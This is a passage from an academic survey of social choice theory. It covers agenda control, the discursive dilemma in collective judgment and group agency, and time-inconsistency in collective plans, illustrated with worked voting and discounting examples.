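The voters in the example approve each proposal without considering later votes. If the setter has to announce the whole agenda in advance, voters can reason backward from the last vote, as the laboratory committee did when it faced the dealer. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that the setter cannot achieve some outcomes when voters reason this way.

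Their result uses a relation called covering. Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and also beats everything that B beats. If the setter wants sophisticated voters to end up at a target policy that loses to the status quo, she needs a third policy that beats the status quo but loses to the target, so that the voters accept the target to avoid something worse. If the status quo covers the target, no such third policy exists, because everything that loses to the target also loses to the status quo.

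The uncovered set consists of the policies that no other policy covers. Each of them beats every alternative directly or through one intermediate policy. A policy covers any other that is more than 4r farther from the yolk's centre, so the set lies within 4r of the centre. Computer calculations by Miller suggest that it usually extends only about 2r to 2.5r from the centre.

In *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social choice* (1986), McKelvey showed that outcomes also fall in this set when two candidates compete for a large electorate and when the members of a small committee cooperate. His earlier theorem had seemed to imply that the outcome depends entirely on who controls the agenda, but this one suggested that quite different institutions may lead to similar results.

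### A setter who proposes in real time

In Shepsle and Weingast's model, the setter has to follow her announced agenda however the votes go. But many committee chairs and party leaders can wait for the result of one vote before choosing the next proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that in many settings this flexibility gives the setter her favourite policy, even when every voter is sophisticated.

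Their model has a default policy and a known number of rounds. In each round the setter, who has no vote, proposes a policy, and the voters choose between it and the default. The winner becomes the next default, and the winner of the last round takes effect. The setter cannot commit in advance to future proposals. Everyone knows everyone's preferences.

Their main example has four policies, which the setter ranks W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. Three voters could have the following rankings.

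| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

With one round left, the setter proposes the policy she likes best among those that a majority prefers to the default. If the default is Z, only Y beats it, so the outcome is Y. In the same way, a default of Y leads to X, and a default of X leads to W. If the default is W, she keeps it. The outcomes with more rounds follow from these one-round outcomes.

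| Current default | Outcome with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
| W | W | W | W |

With two rounds left and Z as the default, the setter proposes Y. If the voters accept, the last round starts from Y and ends at X. If they refuse, it starts from Z and ends at Y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so they accept. With three rounds left and Z as the default, she again proposes Y. Accepting it now leads to W and refusing it leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y, and majorities then accept X and W in the next two rounds.

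All three voters prefer Z, where they started, to W. Voter 1 even votes to replace Z, his favourite, with Y, which he likes least. He does so because if Z survived to the last round, voters 2 and 3 would replace it with Y anyway. The voters could keep Z if they could all commit to rejecting every proposal, but voters 2 and 3 would want to break that commitment in the last round. With a fixed agenda, the setter could not have obtained W, which Z covers, and could have obtained only X.

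### Manipulability

The setter succeeds in this example because, for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer to it. Ali and colleagues call this condition manipulability. They assume that the number of policies is finite and that nobody is indifferent between any two. They then prove that if manipulability holds and the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one, the setter obtains her favourite from every starting point. If manipulability fails, there are starting points from which she never does.

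It usually fails when there is only one issue. In the committee whose five members favour tax rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, a setter who wants 50 can move the rate from 20 to almost 40, because the median member, at 30, slightly prefers that to 20. Further rounds do not help her, because a majority will reject any higher rate and she will not propose a lower one.

With three or more issues, manipulability holds for almost every arrangement of ideal points. The proof starts with small steps from the current policy at right angles to the direction of the setter's ideal point, which leave her almost as well off as before. With three issues, these steps form a plane, and a majority will nearly always favour one of them, for the same reason that Plott's condition nearly always fails. The setter can then tilt that step slightly towards her ideal point, so that both she and the majority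 gain. With two issues, the steps form a line. A line has a median, so there may be no step along it that a majority wants. Manipulability with two issues always fails if the setter's ideal point is outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points.

A setter with a one- or two-issue bill can therefore gain by adding another issue, even one on which she already has what she wants. Money is especially useful to her because, if proposals can include transfers between members, manipulability holds under any voting rule that gives no voter a veto. Three rounds are then enough for any rule that requires at most a two-thirds majority.

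### Which assumptions matter

The number of rounds matters a good deal. Ali and colleagues show that the setter gets the same outcome as she would if voters were sincere and she proposed her favourite acceptable change each time. The yolk therefore still limits outward movement, and a legislature with many members and a small yolk might run out of rounds before she got far. The theorem is more worrying for small or polarised bodies, and for budgets in which members can trade money.

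The setter's power also depends on the rounds having a known end. If talks can continue indefinitely, the setter in the four-policy example can get only Y from a starting point of Z. The voters know that if they accepted X, she would then replace it with W. Voters 2 and 3 prefer Y to W, so they refuse to leave Y. With a deadline, she can offer X in the last round, and the voters can be sure she won't change it afterwards. This gives a setter a reason to invent a deadline, perhaps by creating a crisis or attaching her proposal to a bill that must pass by a certain date.

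Complete information is a strong assumption, because a setter can misjudge what a majority will accept. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov 2024) studies a setter who keeps making proposals until the voters accept one, while each voter has private information about which policy is best. Uncertainty alone does not reliably protect the voters, because the setter can do as well as if she knew everything when their information is equally precise. If one voter is much better informed, the setter's power depends on how much the voters' preferences differ.

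Sharing the right to make proposals may protect voters better. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova 2024, revised August 2026) studies a procedure that chooses a new proposer at random in each round. A proposer who puts forward a policy too far to one side of the median risks a later proposal that moves it to the other side, so most do better to propose the median member's ideal point at once. If preferences are roughly symmetric around the median, the group reaches the Condorcet winner in two rounds. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes a procedure that selects the Condorcet winner in one round, in a simple setting where the members' favourite policies are public knowledge.

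Neither procedure fully solves the problem raised by the 2023 theorem. Gersbach and Valkanova assume a single issue, but with several issues there is usually no Condorcet winner. Changing the proposer also does not always disperse power. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier model of spending on local projects in which the proposers take turns and the last one gets what she wants. They leave open how much voters could protect themselves by forming blocs.

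### Whose preference the group acts on

A legislature that meets the theorem's conditions would look coherent from outside, because it would reach the same policy from any starting point and an observer could predict its decisions from one complete and transitive ranking. It might well count as an agent by the behavioural test that Jørgensen and colleagues use. But that ranking would be the agenda setter's, and the majority's preferences would still be circular.

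Control of the agenda can stop a money pump. In Condorcet's example, the dealer needed a majority for each exchange. If a chair decides which offers the committee votes on, the dealer also needs her to put each one to a vote. A chair with transitive preferences who judges each exchange on its merits will refuse at least one, because accepting them all would mean paying to return to the original site. The committee would keep its money, though its members would still disagree.

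An observer could find out whose goal the group is pursuing by watching how its decisions change when its members change. If the group has one issue to decide and no agenda setter, its decisions follow the median member. Under the 2023 theorem, replacing ordinary members does not change the policy as long as manipulability still holds, but a new agenda setter with different aims can reverse it at once.

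Researchers have studied laboratory committees, school budget referendums and the Russian parliament to see how closely real bodies fit this description. Ali and colleagues cite research that found that committee chairs in the United States Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and another study that found that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. These findings are evidence that control of the agenda is valuable, but they fall well short of showing that chairs always get their way.

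## Theorems on collective judgment and the dispute over whether group agents must be rational

Groups have to decide what is true as well as what they want. A promotions committee, for example, judges whether a candidate has the right qualifications and enough experience before deciding on the promotion. The test here is whether a group's judgments are logically consistent with one another.

### Three judges and a contract

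In the standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q), so liability is equivalent to "P and Q".

| | Valid contract (P)? | Breach (Q)? | Liable (P and Q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
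| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent. The court finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, yet it does not hold the defendant liable. As in Condorcet's example, a different group of judges forms each majority, and only judge 3 belongs to both of the majorities that accept the premises.

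Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who work on the economics of law, drew attention to this problem in 1986 and later supplied the contract example. Legal scholars called it the doctrinal paradox and saw it as a hard choice between counting votes on the reasons and counting votes on the result. Pettit saw that any group that bases its decisions on shared reasons, not just a court, can reach inconsistent answers when it decides connected questions by majority vote. He called this the discursive dilemma.

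List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give the example of three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each point passes by two votes to one.

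### The 2002 theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not confined to majority voting. They consider rules that take a set of judgments from each of two or more members and produce one set for the group. The propositions include P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation. Each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the propositions he or she accepts). List and Pettit ask for a rule that meets four conditions:

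- The rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments (universal domain).
- The result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments, so nobody's opinion has special weight (anonymity).
- The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition (systematicity).
- The group's judgments are also complete, consistent and deductively closed (collective rationality).

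No rule meets all four. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat two propositions alike if they have the same number of supporters. In the contract case, P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the negation, but "P and Q" implies P, which the group has not accepted.

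The proof extends to any larger odd number of members. If the extra members are added in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both, the three propositions still have equal support. If the number of members is even, "P and Q" can have exactly as many supporters as its negation. The group must then accept both or neither, and collective rationality rules out both options.

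Because the proof relies only on equal support, it also covers rules that require two-thirds of the votes or unanimity. Systematicity looks like the easiest condition to give up, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. It forbids a group to treat its reasons differently from its conclusions, as people do when they argue from reasons to conclusions.

### How the theorem relates to Arrow's

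List and Pettit's 2004 companion article, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, compares the theorem with Arrow's. A preference can be restated as a judgment, such as "A is better than B", so a majority cycle is a discursive dilemma about rankings. Condorcet's committee, for example, accepts "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" by majority vote but rejects "A is better than C", though every member agrees that "better than" is transitive.

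Translating judgments into preferences is harder. A judge's opinion shows which combination of answers the judge thinks correct, but not how he or she would rank the others. If the judges did rank them, a court could face a discursive dilemma without a majority cycle. Suppose judges 1 and 3 both consider judge 2's answers, a breach but no valid contract, the next best after their own. That combination beats every other one in a head-to-head vote, because no rival is the first choice of both judge 1 and judge 3. Other rankings form a cycle even though the votes on contract, breach and liability are consistent.

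Neither theorem follows directly from the other. List and Pettit's theorem requires anonymity, which is stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators, and systematicity, which is stronger than his independence condition, but it does not require his Pareto condition.

Franz Dietrich and List in 2007, and Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman in 2010, proved a more general result that implies Arrow's theorem. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) explains that this result keeps universal domain and collective rationality but weakens the other conditions. The group must accept whatever all its members accept, and its judgment on each proposition must depend only on their judgments on that proposition. If the propositions have enough logical connections, only a dictatorship satisfies all these conditions. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends this research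 to judgments about what is possible or necessary.

P, Q and "P and Q" do not have enough connections on their own. A court could adopt a rule of accepting each of them if every judge does, and accepting its negation otherwise. Its judgments would always be consistent, and it would have no dictator. But any one judge could block a finding of contract, breach or liability, and in the example the court would find that there was neither a contract nor a breach.

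### Voting on the reasons or on the result

Under a premise-based procedure, the group votes on the reasons and derives the conclusion from the results. The court would find that there was a contract and a breach, and so hold the defendant liable. The group gives up systematicity, because it ignores the members' votes on the conclusion. This is a considerable drawback in the workers' case, where the procedure imposes a loss of pay that nobody in the company supports.

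The members must also agree on which propositions count as reasons. One judge might decide whether there was a contract and then infer whether the defendant is liable, while another is surer about liability and revises a premise to fit. The premises must be logically independent, or the dilemma can reappear among them.

A conclusion-based procedure counts only the votes on the result, so the defendant is not liable. The court respects the majority's verdict but cannot fully explain it, because the verdict implies that at least one premise is false and the court has not judged which one. Its judgments are therefore incomplete. If a later case depends on whether the contract was valid, the first decision provides no answer.

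The premise-based procedure also encourages strategic voting. Judge 1 believes that there was a contract and no breach. If all the judges vote honestly on the premises, the court will hold the defendant liable, which judge 1 thinks is wrong. Judge 1 can get the verdict he or she believes correct by voting that there was no contract. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a judge who cares only about the verdict has no reason to misreport, because only the vote between the two verdicts counts.

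Dietrich and List return to this problem in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026). They conclude that when a group judges three or more connected issues, it may be impossible in practice to find an acceptable rule that no member can manipulate. Whether members will manipulate a rule depends on how much they know about one another's judgments and whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome.

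### Deciding questions in sequence

A group can also take up questions one at a time and treat its earlier answers as settled. Purposive groups often have to work this way. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If it also refuses to borrow, its earlier votes require the cuts, even if most members now oppose them.

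Sequential voting guarantees consistency, but the result depends on the order. The court could reach any of three sets of answers:

| Order of voting | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | yes | yes | yes, by implication |
| Contract, liability, breach | yes | no, by implication | no |
| Breach, liability, contract | no, by implication | yes | no |

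An agenda setter who cared about only one of the three questions could get either answer to it without changing anyone's mind. Every vote the court held would still be an honest majority decision.

Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, prove that sequential voting can lead to exactly those consistent sets of answers that agree with the majority as far as possible. A set does this if no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more. The court could never find that there was neither a contract nor a breach, because that would agree with the majority only on liability. Nehring and colleagues therefore reject the political scientist William Riker's claim that majority rule is confused in theory when there is no Condorcet winner. In their view, the majority's opinion is still meaningful but may leave several answers open.

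They also find that the harm from inconsistency varies with the kind of decision. When a group ranks options or sorts items into classes, slight inconsistencies between majorities can make the answer to every question depend on the order in which the questions are decided, much as in McKelvey's theorem. Inconsistency is a milder problem when a group selects a committee or divides resources.

### Comparing whole sets of answers

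The order does not matter if the group compares complete sets of answers. Under the median rule, a distance-based procedure, the group chooses the consistent set with the fewest disagreements with members' own answers, added up across all members. Nehring and colleagues study a family of distance-based rules and show that, under a mild condition, only the median rule always yields the majority's answers when they are consistent.

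In the three-judge case the rule gives a tie, because each of the three sets in the table has four disagreements in total. Now suppose there are nine judges. Four share judge 1's opinion, two share judge 2's and three share judge 3's. Majorities find a contract by 7 to 2 and a breach by 5 to 4, but reject liability by 6 to 3. The median rule reverses the narrowest majority, so the court concludes that there was a contract but no breach.

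Systematicity fails here too, because the judgment on breach depends on the votes about contract and liability. This again allows strategic voting. If the two judges who share judge 2's opinion cared most about establishing a breach, they could pretend to believe that the contract was valid and the defendant liable. The majorities would then be consistent, and the court would find a breach. The choice of questions also affects the result, because splitting one question into several equivalent ones gives it more weight.

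### Requiring more agreement, or delegating

If a group votes on k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, it can avoid contradictions by accepting only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. With the court's three propositions, this means more than two-thirds. The rule works because at least one person belongs to every majority, and that person is consistent. A two-thirds rule prevents cycles among three options for the same reason. But the group's judgments may be incomplete. The court of nine could agree that there was a contract but would have no judgment on breach or liability. List and Pettit think that in most situations a group that needed such broad agreement would remain in "suspended animation".

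Majority voting also produces consistent judgments if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all its supporters stand on one side and all its opponents on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority's judgments are those of the person in the middle, as in Black's result on single-peaked preferences. Discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, though List and Pettit note that this is uncertain.

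Delegation gives up anonymity instead. The group can adopt one person's judgments as its own, or let a chair decide only when majority votes conflict. List and Pettit believe that many corporations implicitly rely on a form of delegation in which directors keep the company's position consistent and shareholders can revolt if the directors do this badly.

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Majority Judgment for Collective Beliefs and Science*, argues that when people can grade propositions, a group should not simply side with the larger number of people. He extends to beliefs a rule called Majority Judgment, which is based on the median grade. Grades carry more information than yes-or-no votes, but using them does not by itself remove the dilemma. If the judges replaced each yes with a high grade and each no with a low one, the median would be high for contract and breach and low for liability.

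### From consistent judgments to group agents

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit use these results to argue that some groups are agents in their own right. People think something has gone wrong when the beliefs and intentions they ascribe to a court or a company conflict. But no acceptable rule that settles each proposition by the members' votes on that proposition can guarantee consistency. A group that is reliably consistent must therefore have some attitudes that its members' views on the same proposition do not determine. The workers' company, for instance, could favour a pay sacrifice that every worker opposes.

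A group's judgments as a whole depend on how its members are organised and what they think and do, but its judgment on a particular proposition need not match theirs. List and Pettit do not suggest that the group has a mind independent of its members. Someone who knew the rule and the workers' votes on the three reasons could still calculate the company's judgment on the sacrifice.

Pettit, whose slogan is that group agents are "made, not born", adds that groups of this kind have to reason. An animal's beliefs and desires fit together fairly well because of how its brain works, and a person can improve the fit by thinking. Voting gives a group no built-in tendency toward consistency, so someone has to notice that today's majority contradicts last month's and get the members to decide what to revise.

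List and Pettit's model for this is a straw-vote procedure, in which members vote provisionally on a new proposition and check the result against what the group already accepts. If the two conflict, the members vote on which judgment to change. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, points out that this last vote can fail too. The court, for example, could change its judgment on the contract, the breach or the liability, and three options are enough for a majority cycle.

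Pettit argues that certain groups come under overwhelming pressure to reason collectively, even if this leads them to views that all their members reject. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* raises the question of how such reasoning could begin, since a group would seem to need to be an agent before it could reason. The problem is less serious if the pressure acts on the members. A party's founders, for example, know that voters may distrust a contradictory programme, and they can adopt a procedure for resolving conflicts before the party has any beliefs of its own.

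### Why a group agent should have to be rational

The economist Robert Sugden challenged List and Pettit's requirement that group agents be rational in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of their book. Their theory needs that requirement because without it a group could decide every proposition by majority vote and accept any contradictions that resulted.

List and Pettit defend the requirement on practical grounds, arguing that badly conflicting judgments cannot guide action. This is true of only some conflicts. The court in the example can still act by dismissing the claim, and the contradiction matters only when someone relies on the court's reasons. A party in opposition can promise lower taxes, more defence spending and no cuts elsewhere, but it has to give something up once it must write a budget. So a group needs consistency only among the judgments that bear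 on one action, not among everything it accepts.

They also argue that groups have to answer to their members and to outsiders for what they do. This is a good reason to want a group to be consistent, but an inconsistent group could still be an agent, just as a person who cannot justify a decision has still made it.

Flanagan, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, goes further and argues that group agency is not wholly rational. He reasons that a prime minister knows her own intentions and can tell a spokesman, so the public can learn them without knowing anything about her brain. A group cannot tell its spokesman what it intends, so he must infer its attitude from how the members voted and which rule turns votes into a decision. Flanagan concludes that any group intention people can identify must follow from members' attitudes by a rule. Since List and Pettit have shown that such rules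 can produce inconsistent attitudes, some intentions that people correctly ascribe to groups will not fit the group's beliefs.

In support, he notes that in talking about courts, people treat the result most judges voted for as the court's decision, even when the published reasons reveal majorities that contradict it. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, an empirical test using judicial precedent, similarly finds no gap between the attitudes of the group and those of its members. It suggests instead that people expect less rationality from majority procedures than from individuals.

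The argument about testimony is open to doubt, because competitors who have never seen a board's votes still form reasonable views of a company's aims by watching where it invests. Jørgensen and colleagues' behavioural test does not start from the group's rule either. Flanagan thinks behaviour alone cannot reveal something as specific as a decision to offer a particular contract. He may be right about single decisions, but a company's longer-term aims are often easier to observe than its voting rules.

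Flanagan keeps a minimal standard for groups, which includes transitivity. He observes that people hesitate to ascribe an intention to a group whose majorities form a cycle. His explanation is that counting the votes reveals a cycle but not a conflict between a decision and its reasons. But counting reveals a cycle only if the group votes on every pair of options, and many agendas skip some pairs. If a cycle is a discursive dilemma about rankings, it is also unclear why a group can be an agent despite one kind of inconsistency but not the other.

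Some positions fall between these two. Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, accepts that a group's attitudes can be rational or irrational but denies that the group is an agent that forms beliefs or bears responsibility for its irrationality. A speaker at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference (AAP 2026) argued almost the reverse, that a group can hold conflicting norms and still be an agent. The speaker said that accounts like List and Pettit's overlook interference from within the group, and that people ordinarily keep treating groups as agents despite persistent internal conflict.

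### Whether the group's attitudes help to predict its behaviour

List and Pettit's case for real group agency depends on its usefulness in explaining what groups do, which strategic voting threatens. Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that members often misreport their beliefs on propositions they care less about to get their way on others. Judge 1's false vote would put the court on record as denying that there was a contract, although most of the judges believe there was one. Someone who took the record as the court's belief and expected it to respond to evidence about the contract would misunderstand what the court was doing.

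In *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), Moen concludes that social explanations should do without group agents and look at how the members interact. His *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) develops the idea that group agency is a fiction. Spiegel reaches a similar conclusion in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026). She argues that the usual arguments for group agents, which appeal to parsimony, collective responsibility and the way group facts depend on individual facts, show at most that speaking of group agents is convenient or habitual. On her account, group behaviour is the synchronised behaviour of individuals who depend on one another.

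Moen has identified a real difficulty in predicting what a group will decide next, because that requires knowing what the members want and what they expect of each other. The group's official judgments can mislead anyone making such a prediction, but they can still be useful for predicting what follows from a decision. Once the court has ruled that there was no contract, lawyers and lower courts may act on the ruling whatever the judges privately believe.

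In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) question whether List and Pettit's conditions have much to do with group judgment, arguing that they are not naturally read as descriptions of how groups judge or as standards for how they should. One could also deny that a group's beliefs ought to depend on its members' beliefs. What a panel of doctors should conclude depends on the test results, and if the doctors misread them, even a perfect voting rule will not make the panel's conclusion reasonable. On this view, the impossibility theorems do not apply to what the panel should ideally believe. But if the doctors disagree about what the results show, they still need a way to decide.

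## Theorems on collective plans: why boards may not carry out what they decide

A board can agree on what it wants and what the evidence shows, and still fail to do what it decided last year. A group can be inconsistent over time even if every member, acting alone, would have kept to a plan. This happens because members differ in how patient they are or in how likely they think various outcomes are.

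### Averaging different degrees of patience

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, which is how much a person values a benefit one period away as a fraction of its value if received now. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 values 100 next period at 90 now, and 100 the period after that at 81.

Suppose a firm has two partners with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. It can take 10 on a set date or 14 one period later. The patient partner prefers to wait, because 0.9 × 14 is 12.6, while the impatient partner prefers to take the 10, because 0.5 × 14 is only 7. Neither will change their mind as the date approaches.

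If the firm gives the partners equal weight, it multiplies a benefit next period by 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. It multiplies a benefit two periods away by 0.53, the average of 0.81 and 0.25.

| When the firm chooses | Value of the 10 | Value of the 14 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period ahead | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.53 × 14 = 7.42 | wait for the 14 |
| When the 10 is available | 10 | 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 | take the 10 |

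The firm plans to wait, but then takes the 10. While both payments are far away, the impatient partner cares little about either, so the patient partner's preference decides the plan. Once the 10 is available, the impatient partner wants it strongly enough to change the result.

People show this pattern, called present bias, when they plan to save and then spend instead. Jackson and Yariv (2015) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that when members of a group differ only in patience, the group is present-biased if it maximises a weighted average of their utilities and gives some weight to at least two members with different discount factors.

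### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

The partners could avoid the reversal by agreeing on a discount factor of 0.7 for every period, which would give the firm weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.49. But the firm would then turn down some proposals that both partners want, such as one that brings in 47 now, costs 140 next period and brings in 100 the period after.

| | Now | Next period | Period after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
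| Patient partner (0.9) | 47 | −126 | 81 | 2 |
| Impatient partner (0.5) | 47 | −70 | 25 | 2 |
| Firm (0.7 throughout) | 47 | −98 | 49 | −2 |

The impatient partner likes the early gain and the patient partner likes the late one. A firm with an intermediate discount factor gives too much weight to the loss in the middle.

Jackson and Yariv proved that no compromise between members avoids this problem. They assume that each member has a constant discount factor, that all members evaluate the same stream of spending or consumption, and that some smooth rule combines their utilities into one utility function for the group. If the members all differ in patience, any time-consistent rule that satisfies the Pareto condition must follow one member's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

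The theorem depends on the options including streams that last for several periods. If the partners chose only between single payments at different dates, using a constant discount factor of 0.7 would never rank one payment above another that both partners prefer.

A group can decide by voting without having a utility function. If a majority of a board prefers waiting for the 14 to taking the 10, it will still prefer waiting when the 10 becomes available, because no director's opinion has changed. Voting between two fixed plans therefore prevents the reversal, but three or more plans can produce a majority cycle. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three members whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1, so member 1 cares only about the present and member 3 cares equally about every period. In the table, which scales up their numbers, the members compare the current budget with two ways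 of changing it.

| | Now | Next year | Year after | Value to member 1 | Value to member 2 | Value to member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | +4 | −24 | +24 | +4 | −2 | +4 |
| Plan B | +8 | −24 | +12 | +8 | −1 | −4 |

Members 1 and 3 prefer plan A to the current budget, members 1 and 2 prefer plan B to plan A, and members 2 and 3 prefer the current budget to plan B. Although the members differ only in patience, Black's result does not guarantee that the member of median patience prevails, because the plans do not lie on a single line. They differ in how much money comes early, how much comes in total and how evenly it is spread.

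Such cycles exist whenever there are at least three members, no majority shares a discount factor and the range of possible plans is wide enough. Jackson and Yariv extend the result to other non-dictatorial voting rules. Like McKelvey's theorem, the result shows that a cycle exists somewhere among the possible plans, so a board that considers only a few similar budgets may never encounter one.

### Letting influence shift over time

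Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that the definition of consistency in Jackson and Yariv's theorem combines two requirements. Time consistency, as they define it, means that the best plan today is still the best plan tomorrow. Time invariance means that the group ranks plans for the future in the same way at every date. A group that gives up time invariance can keep its plans without having a dictator.

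To do so, the group multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor after every period. The two partners begin with equal weights. One period later their weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, or about 64 per cent to 36 per cent. The firm's discount factor for the next period is now about 0.76 instead of 0.7, so the 14 is worth 10.6 and the firm waits, as it had planned. (Ma (2023), in a correction to *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, showed that other weights can also work if some members share a discount factor.)

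After ten periods, the patient partner has more than 350 times the impatient partner's weight. This looks fair only if one takes earlier spending into account. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with time-invariant preferences would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, because the planner would ignore the decade of spending Ada had already enjoyed. Most people would think Bertha should keep her money.

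Millner and Heal find time invariance more realistic when the people making the decision change. For example, each generation in a country with an oil field decides afresh how much to extract, and earlier generations can't hold it to their plan. Boards seem closer to this case, because directors come and go, and those who remain do not usually gain votes for having been patient. So although the reply proves that a group can be time-consistent without a dictator, it gives little reason to expect a board to be.

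The best evidence for shifting weights comes from a 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues, which Millner and Heal cite. The study strongly rejected the model with a single discount factor and constant weights, but found considerable support for one whose weights shift in the required way. Millner and Heal consider Jackson and Yariv's laboratory test inconclusive because its subjects never had to return to a plan after the first stage.

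### Pooling beliefs and values

Members of a group may also disagree about the odds. An expected-utility maximiser has a single set of probabilities and a single set of values. A board might try to act like one by averaging its directors' probabilities, averaging their values, and choosing the option with the highest expected value.

Two directors might both want a merger but disagree about whether the new company's headquarters should be in the north or the south. Director 1 values the merger at +10 if the headquarters is in the north and −20 if it is in the south, and director 2 has the opposite values. Each thinks their preferred location is 80 per cent likely, so both expect a gain of 4 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) and support the merger. But the average of their values is −5 wherever the headquarters goes, so a board that uses the averages will reject the merger even though both directors support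 it.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and never to choose a Pareto-dominated outcome. They proved that any formula meeting these conditions, however complex, must take the group's beliefs from a single member.

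One can instead reject the Pareto condition. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that it treats people who agree for conflicting reasons the same as people who agree for shared ones. A memorial article, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. The two directors' support for the merger is likewise spurious. They cannot both be right about the odds, so the board may be wise to refuse it. On this view, a board can be a consistent expected-utility maximiser, but it will sometimes reject what every director wants.

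### Plans that depend on news

Disagreement about the odds can also make a board depart from its plans. In *Ambiguity and the corporation* (2017), Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak model a board whose directors all want the highest return for the company but disagree about its prospects. The board decides whether to invest in a project, then receives news and decides whether to continue. It averages the directors' probabilities, giving each director the same weight throughout as at the start.

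Suppose a board of two directors with equal influence is considering a project that costs $405,000 and leads to a progress report. If the report is good, the project is worth $450,000. If the report is bad, the board can either abandon the project and recover $400,000, or continue and receive $1 million if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails.

| | Director 1 | Director 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
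| Chance of a bad report | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of success after a bad report | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Value if the board would abandon after a bad report | $410,000 | $440,000 | $425,000 |
| Value if the board would continue | $250,000 | $520,000 | $385,000 |

The best plan, judged in advance by the directors' average estimates, is to invest and then abandon the project if the report is bad. After a bad report, however, their average estimate of the chance of success is 50 per cent, which makes continuing worth $500,000. The board therefore continues, even though it had planned to abandon the project in this case.

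The board reverses its plan because director 1 thought a bad report much more likely than director 2 did, and so had more influence on the plan for that case. Once the report arrives, both directors agree that it is bad, so their influence is equal again. To keep its plan, the board would have to give director 1 more weight for having made the better forecast, much as Millner and Heal's partners had to give more weight to the patient partner.

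If the directors foresee the reversal, the board will not invest at all, because a project it would continue even after a bad report is worth only $385,000 on average. Yet both directors would rather invest, and abandon the project if the report is bad, than not invest. The board has chosen a Pareto-dominated outcome because it cannot rely on itself to carry out the better plan.

Directors who can trade may avoid this. Garlappi and colleagues show that the director who values the project most may buy out the others, or the company may sell outsiders a security designed to make the directors agree on what to do later. Trade can also lead to too much investment.

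Another remedy is to combine beliefs differently. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) proves that, given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, a group can both maximise expected utility and update its beliefs correctly only if it takes an ordinary average of its members' values and a geometric average of their beliefs. A geometric average involves multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. In the example, a board that used this method would judge from the beginning that the chance of success after a bad report is 50 per cent, so it would never plan to abandon the project. It would still reject the merger that both directors wanted.

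### Voting to start a project and voting to end it

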